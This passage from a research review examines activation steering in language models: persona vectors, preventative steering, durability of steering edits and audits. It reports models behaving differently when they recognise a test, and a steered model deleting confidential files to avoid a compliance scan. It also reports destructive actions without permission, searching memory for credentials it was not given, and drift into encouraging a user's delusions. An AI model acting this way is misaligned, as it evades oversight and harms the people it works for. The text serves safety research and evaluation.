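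A further experiment added steering vectors from a fine-tuned model to the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one layer at a time and at several strengths. Unsafe answers were most common with steering at middle layers and rare at early or late ones. The slopes were noisy and showed no trend with depth, whereas fine-tuning the same model on the same trait gave slopes that fell almost steadily from early to late layers. The best layer for steering therefore doesn't indicate which layers to train or how far the trained behaviour will spread.

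Noise could have hidden a weak trend at layers where steering barely changed the rate of unsafe answers. The same study suggests that a model's rate on the trained subject is a more dependable predictor. With lines fitted on four models, the researchers used this rate to predict the spread in the fifth, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. This requires some training, but a developer who has calibrated the line can estimate the spread without testing every subject.

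When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to be sycophantic on one subject, it was about as sycophantic on other subjects, whichever layers they updated. They trained only towards sycophancy, so it remains untested whether training a model to flatter less on legal questions would also make it flatter less on other subjects.

### Vectors that keep working as the model changes

A prototype is more useful if the vector still means the same thing after the model has changed. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 checkpoints. They replaced the usual system prompt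 with a description of a character called Alex and asked how Alex would act, because early checkpoints can't follow instructions.

Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The researchers scaled the coefficient to the size of the residual stream, so the stream's growth during training can't explain the result. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results. The timing varied by trait, with the effect of the evil vector levelling off by about 12 billion tokens and humour still barely steerable at the end of pretraining.

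The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Their success is weaker evidence of a stable direction than it seems, because directions about as far from the sycophancy vector in *SteerCheck* still had most of its effect. The early vectors may share a useful component with the later ones but otherwise point in different directions.

The result suggests that a vector a developer builds on one checkpoint will probably still steer a later one, but it doesn't show how the later model will behave without the vector. The later stages of training changed the strength of some vectors more than others. Training on example conversations weakened the impolite vector but not the evil or sycophantic ones, which weakened only when the model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could measure these changes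 only after the training was done.

### Adding the vector during training

Developers can also use a tested vector during training. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning on data that might teach it, then remove the vector. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards it.

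Suppose that fitting the data requires the activation to move 3 units along the trait vector. Without steering, training changes the weights so that they supply all 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the weights end up supplying only 1, and that shift remains when the developer removes the vector. Adding 4 would make the weights supply −1, leaving the model with less of the trait than it had at the start. Subtracting 2 would make them supply 5.

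*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that steering away from a misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the trained model more misaligned. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24 to 50 per cent in the 7B model, across three training runs at each size. Random directions caused no rise.

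Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, looked at the training signal itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on strongly malicious answers and measured

$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},\ v\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. A positive $C$ means that training pushes the activation towards the trait, and a negative one means that it pushes away. Adding the vector turned $C$ from positive to negative. After training, the score for malice was 33.3 out of 100 with the vector and 91.7 without it. A random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95 per cent.

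The simple arithmetic only partly explains the protection. When the researchers removed the gradient's component along the vector, the protection weakened but didn't disappear. Across six traits and four models, the size of the shift in the gradient also didn't predict how well the method worked.

Even so, preventative steering is some of the best evidence that a vector and a weight change can have the same effect. If adding the vector makes part of the learning unnecessary, the two must overlap. The match is not exact, because the vector also interfered with learning harmless behaviour. When Grant and colleagues wrote the malicious answers entirely in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals. Adding the vector during training reduced this to 50.8 per cent, and stronger steering prevented nearly all of the capitalisation.

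### The audit of preventative steering

Anthropic found little or no loss of general knowledge from preventative steering, but its tests did not cover refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the method on three models and measured whether they carried out harmful requests. The table compares fine-tuning without the vector to fine-tuning with the vector at a coefficient of 3. Attack success is the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that the model carried out, and the last column gives the remaining trait score, out of 100. Without the vector, the trait scores were between 89 and 100.

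| Training data and vector | Model | Attack success without | Attack success with | Trait remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

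The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. One possible reason is that the data teaches a model to answer when it should decline, which also makes it refuse less often. The vector may have stopped the model from learning this broader habit, but not from learning to invent facts. General knowledge and coherence changed little, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change in refusal.

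The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which differed between safety tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench didn't change, but on XSTest the model complied with 59 per cent of unsafe prompts instead of 42. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. Tang and colleagues also chose the layers for the 14B model by matching the relative depth of those in the 7B model, without a sweep.

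They measured refusal only for the trained models. When they steered the original models without training them, they recorded only the trait and the coherence of the text. It is therefore unknown whether a steering test with the hallucination vector would have revealed its connection with refusal, the kind of side effect a prototype should expose. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict which other behaviours steering with a vector will strengthen or weaken, using the model's weights and its unsteered answers. A developer would still need evidence that training has the same side effects as steering.

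### Training on steered answers

One way to make the trained model resemble the steered one is to train on steered answers, as *VSPO* does with reinforcement learning. Each answer receives the reward

$$r = r_0 + \alpha\beta$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for a correct answer, $\beta$ is the steering coefficient that produced it, and $\alpha$ sets how much the behaviour counts. The update applies to the model without the vector, so the model learns to write such answers unaided.

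For example, let $\alpha$ be 1, and suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and a wrong one adds 0. The total reward is then 1.3 for a correct answer steered at 0.3, 1 for a correct unsteered answer, and 0.3 for a wrong answer steered at 0.3. Training therefore favours steered answers that stay correct and discards those in which steering spoiled the reasoning.

The method helps most when the original model rarely shows the behaviour, because ordinary reinforcement learning can't reward answers the model never tries, and steering produces such answers. In a simplified model, the researchers prove that *VSPO* needs fewer updates than adding a behaviour reward to unsteered answers, provided that steering separates good answers from bad ones well enough. On maths and general knowledge questions, they report better control over four behaviours, including answer length and expressed confidence,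 with accuracy preserved or improved.

This makes the steering test more directly relevant to training than it is for ordinary fine-tuning, because the developer can read samples of the text that training will reward. Training also passes on the vector's faults, because the behaviour part of the reward depends on the coefficient and nobody checks whether the text shows the behaviour. If a vector for expert explanations also makes answers longer, training will reward length as well as expertise. The coefficients run only from −0.3 to 0.3, so a test at a much larger coefficient would preview text that the training never uses.

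### When further training brings the old behaviour back

A developer who is satisfied with a steered model might skip the training and write the steering into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* examines what happens when someone later fine-tunes such a model for another purpose. The researchers edited five models to remove or weaken the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. They then trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and others by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model that imitates people's ratings. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

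| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

They measured how much of the steering effect survived by dividing the remaining change in behaviour by the original change. For Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, this is

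$$\frac{0.96 - 0.51}{0.96 - 0.01} \approx 0.47$$

so a little under half of the effect remained. On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69 per cent of the effect and RLHF removed 2 per cent. The two used different data, so the gap doesn't show that RLHF is gentler in general. Only about 0.1 per cent of the supervised examples contained a refusal, and the researchers suggest that these few were enough to bring the behaviour back.

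A second edit, which made answers shorter, lasted better on average. It survived supervised fine-tuning in all three Llama models, but most of it disappeared in Qwen3-14B and all of it in SOLAR-10.7B. Few examples in the supervised data directly opposed short answers, which may be why the edit lasted in the Llama models.

Further training restored on average only 0.4 per cent of what the edit to the weights had removed along the steering direction, even in models that had gone back to refusing. Those models must have started refusing again by some other means. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to track a trait by monitoring its vector, as the persona vector results suggest is possible. In SOLAR-10.7B, refusal returned fully while the edit stayed almost intact, so a developer who checked only the edited weights would have missed the change.

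## How developers and auditors use steering to test models

Developers and auditors also use steering outside training, to see how a model behaves when they suppress or strengthen one of its representations. Several examples appear in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish on a new model's abilities and safety.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because the situation looks like a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to measure this problem with 100 invented scenarios, known as honeypots, that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80 per cent of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Discarding those answers might not be enough, because the model could represent a scenario as a test without writing that it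 was one.

The researchers therefore steered at every token against 14 vectors linked to testing or fiction. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, including one for "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on such scenarios during training. The other four each came from a single contrast pair. In one pair, one text described the Assistant as being tested and the other described it as having a conversation with a user.

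Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some vectors also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8–9 per cent. The rest left it at zero or between 1 and 5 per cent. In one scenario, company emails showed that the AI had shared confidential techniques with students and that a compliance scan would soon find the files. The unsteered model refused to delete the files. When the testing vector was suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted them.

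Ten random features of the same length produced no misaligned actions, so the disturbance alone probably wasn't the cause. But the steered model deleted the files without the written deliberation that usually precedes such an act, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. A vector could also combine a representation of testing with one of ethical behaviour, although the wording of the pairs makes this less likely.

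The researchers tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effects without badly garbling the text. This helps find the worst case but doesn't show how often the model would misbehave outside a test. They note that the steered model still did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots. But with 100 prompts, a measured rate of 9 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 16, which is too wide to tell the two models apart. A second test, with 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, did show a difference. Steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. Steering had no effect in a third test, about financial crime.

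### Later system cards

Anthropic then removed some training material that it suspected of making models more alert to tests, and repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. It changed the method further for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Steering strengths in the table are fractions of the average activation length at the middle layer.

| Model | Layers steered | Strength | Controls | Effect on misaligned behaviour in simulated audits |
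|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Middle layer | 0.25 | Random features | Modest rise, with a weaker rise from the controls |
| Opus 4.6 | All layers | 0.1 | Pairs of unrelated sentences | Moderate rise from one of four vectors |
| Mythos Preview | All layers | 0.1 | Pairs of unrelated sentences | Moderate rise from all three vectors |

In these audits, another AI model plays the user and sets up situations that might provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested influenced Opus 4.5 noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5, but warns that the vectors and evaluations differed. The choice of layers makes later comparisons harder. Steering at every layer with a strength of 0.1 isn't necessarily weaker than steering at one layer with a strength of 0.25. In a model with 50 layers, 50 vectors of strength 0.1 pointing the same way would add up to five times the size of a typical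 middle-layer activation, if later layers cancelled none of it. The larger effect in Opus 4.6 could therefore come from the model or from the new way of steering it.

For Opus 4.6, the vector with the moderate effect contrasted testing with conversation. It mainly made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts. Anthropic says the model might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in the evaluations. Alternatively, it says, suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect it in real use.

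On separate tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Opus 4.6 misbehaved at a rate near zero with or without steering. However, the steering had not fully removed the model's representation of being tested. When the researchers used a second model to translate activations from the blackmail test into words, the translations still often referred to an evaluation, even though steering had nearly eliminated written remarks about testing. The result therefore can't show how the model would behave if it didn't represent the scenario as a test.

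Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. Steering increased cooperation with misuse more than other kinds of misbehaviour, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of the model, so they are only indirect evidence about the released one. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of a later card, reports that suppressing the same kind of representation increased deception more than it had in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before release.

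### A check against known behaviour

None of these results can be checked, because nobody knows how the models would behave if they believed the scenarios were real. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently in evaluations and in ordinary use, so that they knew its behaviour in both. The model learned to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in evaluations. A steering vector built from the model before this training made the trained model write code during an evaluation as it would in ordinary use.

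This result is good evidence that suppressing a model's representation of testing can reveal behaviour that doesn't appear while the representation is active. However, type hints are harmless, and the researchers had deliberately linked them to evaluation. A steering vector might work less well on behaviour that depends on several cues.

Anthropic used contrast prompts from this study for two of the vectors in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In Opus 4.6, both had much smaller effects than the vector from the single testing-versus-conversation pair. That vector had the largest effect, but Hua and colleagues had not checked it against known behaviour. A prompt set that works in one model may not be the best in another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that steering a representation of being tested can change how readily models comply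 with harmful requests.

### What makes a model act rashly

The Mythos Preview card also uses steering to investigate a fault that testers had already seen. Early versions sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files while working as a programming assistant. The researchers took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue them with different steering vectors added.

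Vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia and careful personality traits had the opposite effect. Anthropic tested many vectors but describes only the groups that had reliable effects, so readers can't tell how many others did nothing.

The researchers then looked at transcripts without steering. Positive-emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless steps in similar transcripts, and the vectors for frustration and care were less active. This check is a valuable addition to a steering test because it shows that the model's activations also shift in the same direction without steering, though it doesn't show that they shift as far as steering pushed them.

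Another experiment shows why testers should read the answers as well as count them. In one transcript, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Adding a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, and so did subtracting it. The model pursued the task by ordinary means when the feature was subtracted, but called the task unsafe and refused when it was added. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval dominates when the steering is strong.

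The card also includes a warning about using steering to predict the effect of training. The effects of individual features often changed during training, and the researchers found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and how much training had shifted its activity.

### The Assistant Axis

Steering can also show what happens when a chat model stops behaving like an assistant. In its Assistant Axis work (2026), Anthropic had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the models' activations. The axis is the average activation for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for the other characters. It closely matched the direction along which the characters' activations varied most, and a similar axis already existed in versions of the models not yet trained as assistants.

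Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities. Some invented human life stories and years of professional experience. When steered strongly, they sometimes wrote mystical prose whatever the question. Steering towards the Assistant made them harder to draw into role-play and less likely to give harmful answers when tested with 1,100 attempts to get round their safety training.

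Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, as Anthropic had found with persona vectors. The researchers therefore changed activations only when they left the normal range. If $p$ is the activation's position along the axis, $\hat a$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lower limit of the range, this amounts to

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - p)\,\hat a$$

With a limit of 2, a token at −1 moves up to 2, while a token at 4 stays at 4. This method, called activation capping, roughly halved the rate of harmful answers without lowering benchmark scores.

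The researchers also simulated thousands of conversations without steering. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code, but drifted away when users revealed emotional distress or pressed them about their nature. Models that had drifted further were more likely to later comply with a harmful request, though some characters far from the Assistant end remained harmless. In one simulated conversation, Qwen answered cautiously at first but later encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened it. When the researchers repeated the user's messages with capping, Qwen remained cautious.

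Steering away from the Assistant therefore imitates a drift that can happen in ordinary use. This makes the milder steering results more credible, but not the mystical prose, which appeared only at high strengths.

### Sorting 53 traits

Auditors can run many steering tests to map which behaviours a model shows, which it can be pushed into and which resist steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) did this for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered general style and personality, clinical work, primary teaching and agentic tasks.

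They built a persona vector for each trait from the model's own answers and steered with it at several candidate layers, using coefficients up to 2.5. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 100. They sorted the traits by the average score without steering and the average gain at the highest coefficient:

- **Natural:** the unsteered score is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10.
- **Steerable:** the unsteered score is below 70 and the gain is at least 10, with an upward trend at one or more layers.
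- **Intractable:** the unsteered score is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or the method can't produce a usable vector.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the clinician traits desirable and ten undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were. Exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy were among the traits that steering increased most.

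The labels depend on averaging gains across layers. A trait that gained 40 points at one of five candidate layers and nothing at the other four would have an average gain of 8. If its unsteered score were low, it would count as intractable even though steering works well at one layer. Natural traits also have little room to rise, since a trait that starts at 92 can't gain more than 8. The audit used no negative coefficients, so it doesn't show whether steering could suppress the natural traits. Zeng and colleagues describe the labels as a coarse division, not precise verdicts on each trait.

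The researchers called evil an intractable trait in gpt-oss-20b because their usual method of building a vector failed when the model refused to write the evil examples. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model did work in the original, so the label didn't mean that the model lacked the behaviour.

The audit was also slow for a quick test. Without a limit on answer length, a full sweep takes around 10 GPU-hours per trait, or about 530 GPU-hours for all 53 traits in one model.

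### Testing whether a concept changes a decision

An auditor may want to know whether a model that assesses loan applications takes gender into account. The usual test is to change the name or pronouns in an application and compare the decisions. This test can miss bias triggered by less obvious clues, such as an occupation the model associates with women.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the model's representation of gender instead. They build the vector from texts with varying degrees of gendered language, giving more weight to texts that the model associates more strongly with one gender. They remove explicit signs of gender from the applications and then steer with

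$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat v) + \lambda v$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length 1, $\rho$ is the activation's position along it, and $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 1. The part in brackets first removes whatever the activation already had along the gender direction, so every application starts from the same point.

For example, let the gender vector $v$ be (2, 0) and the activation be (4, 3). Removing the gender component leaves (0, 3), and steering to the two extremes by subtracting or adding $v$ gives (−2, 3) and (2, 3). If the model rates the applicant a good risk with a probability of 0.58 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, its decision depends on the gender direction.

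Cyberey and colleagues used the method in simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They consistently found that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where the usual test suggested little or no bias. They chose the layer using separate texts before steering any decisions, so they couldn't favour a layer because it showed more bias.

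It is harder to show that the vector changes only gender. The texts used to build the vector include stereotyped traits and occupations, and a lender may have a legitimate reason to consider someone's occupation. The researchers report that steering had little effect on other relevant variables and isolated gender better than changing the text did. A second way of rewording the inputs also revealed bias that the usual test had missed, which makes the result more convincing than if it relied on steering alone.

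### Reading the results from outside

A steering test can find a possible behaviour in a real model without any training, and a transcript of it gives testers something specific to look for in realistic conditions. Outsiders have more trouble judging how common the behaviour is, partly because they can't repeat Anthropic's experiments. The Sonnet 4.5 card also doesn't give the strengths as numbers, or the injection layer for the vectors built from contrast pairs. The later cards disclose both, but the researchers chose the strengths by checking when the output began to break down, and they don't report a sweep of layers.

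Reporting only the vectors that worked would make the results look stronger than they are. Anthropic avoids much of this problem in its evaluation-awareness experiments because its system cards also include vectors that had little effect.

Even a complete report does not establish whether the model would reach the steered state without steering. Subtracting a testing vector at every token may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in a real conversation. A developer can check this by recording activations during ordinary use and seeing whether any lie as far along the vector as the steered ones. If some do, the developer can then read what the model wrote in those conversations.
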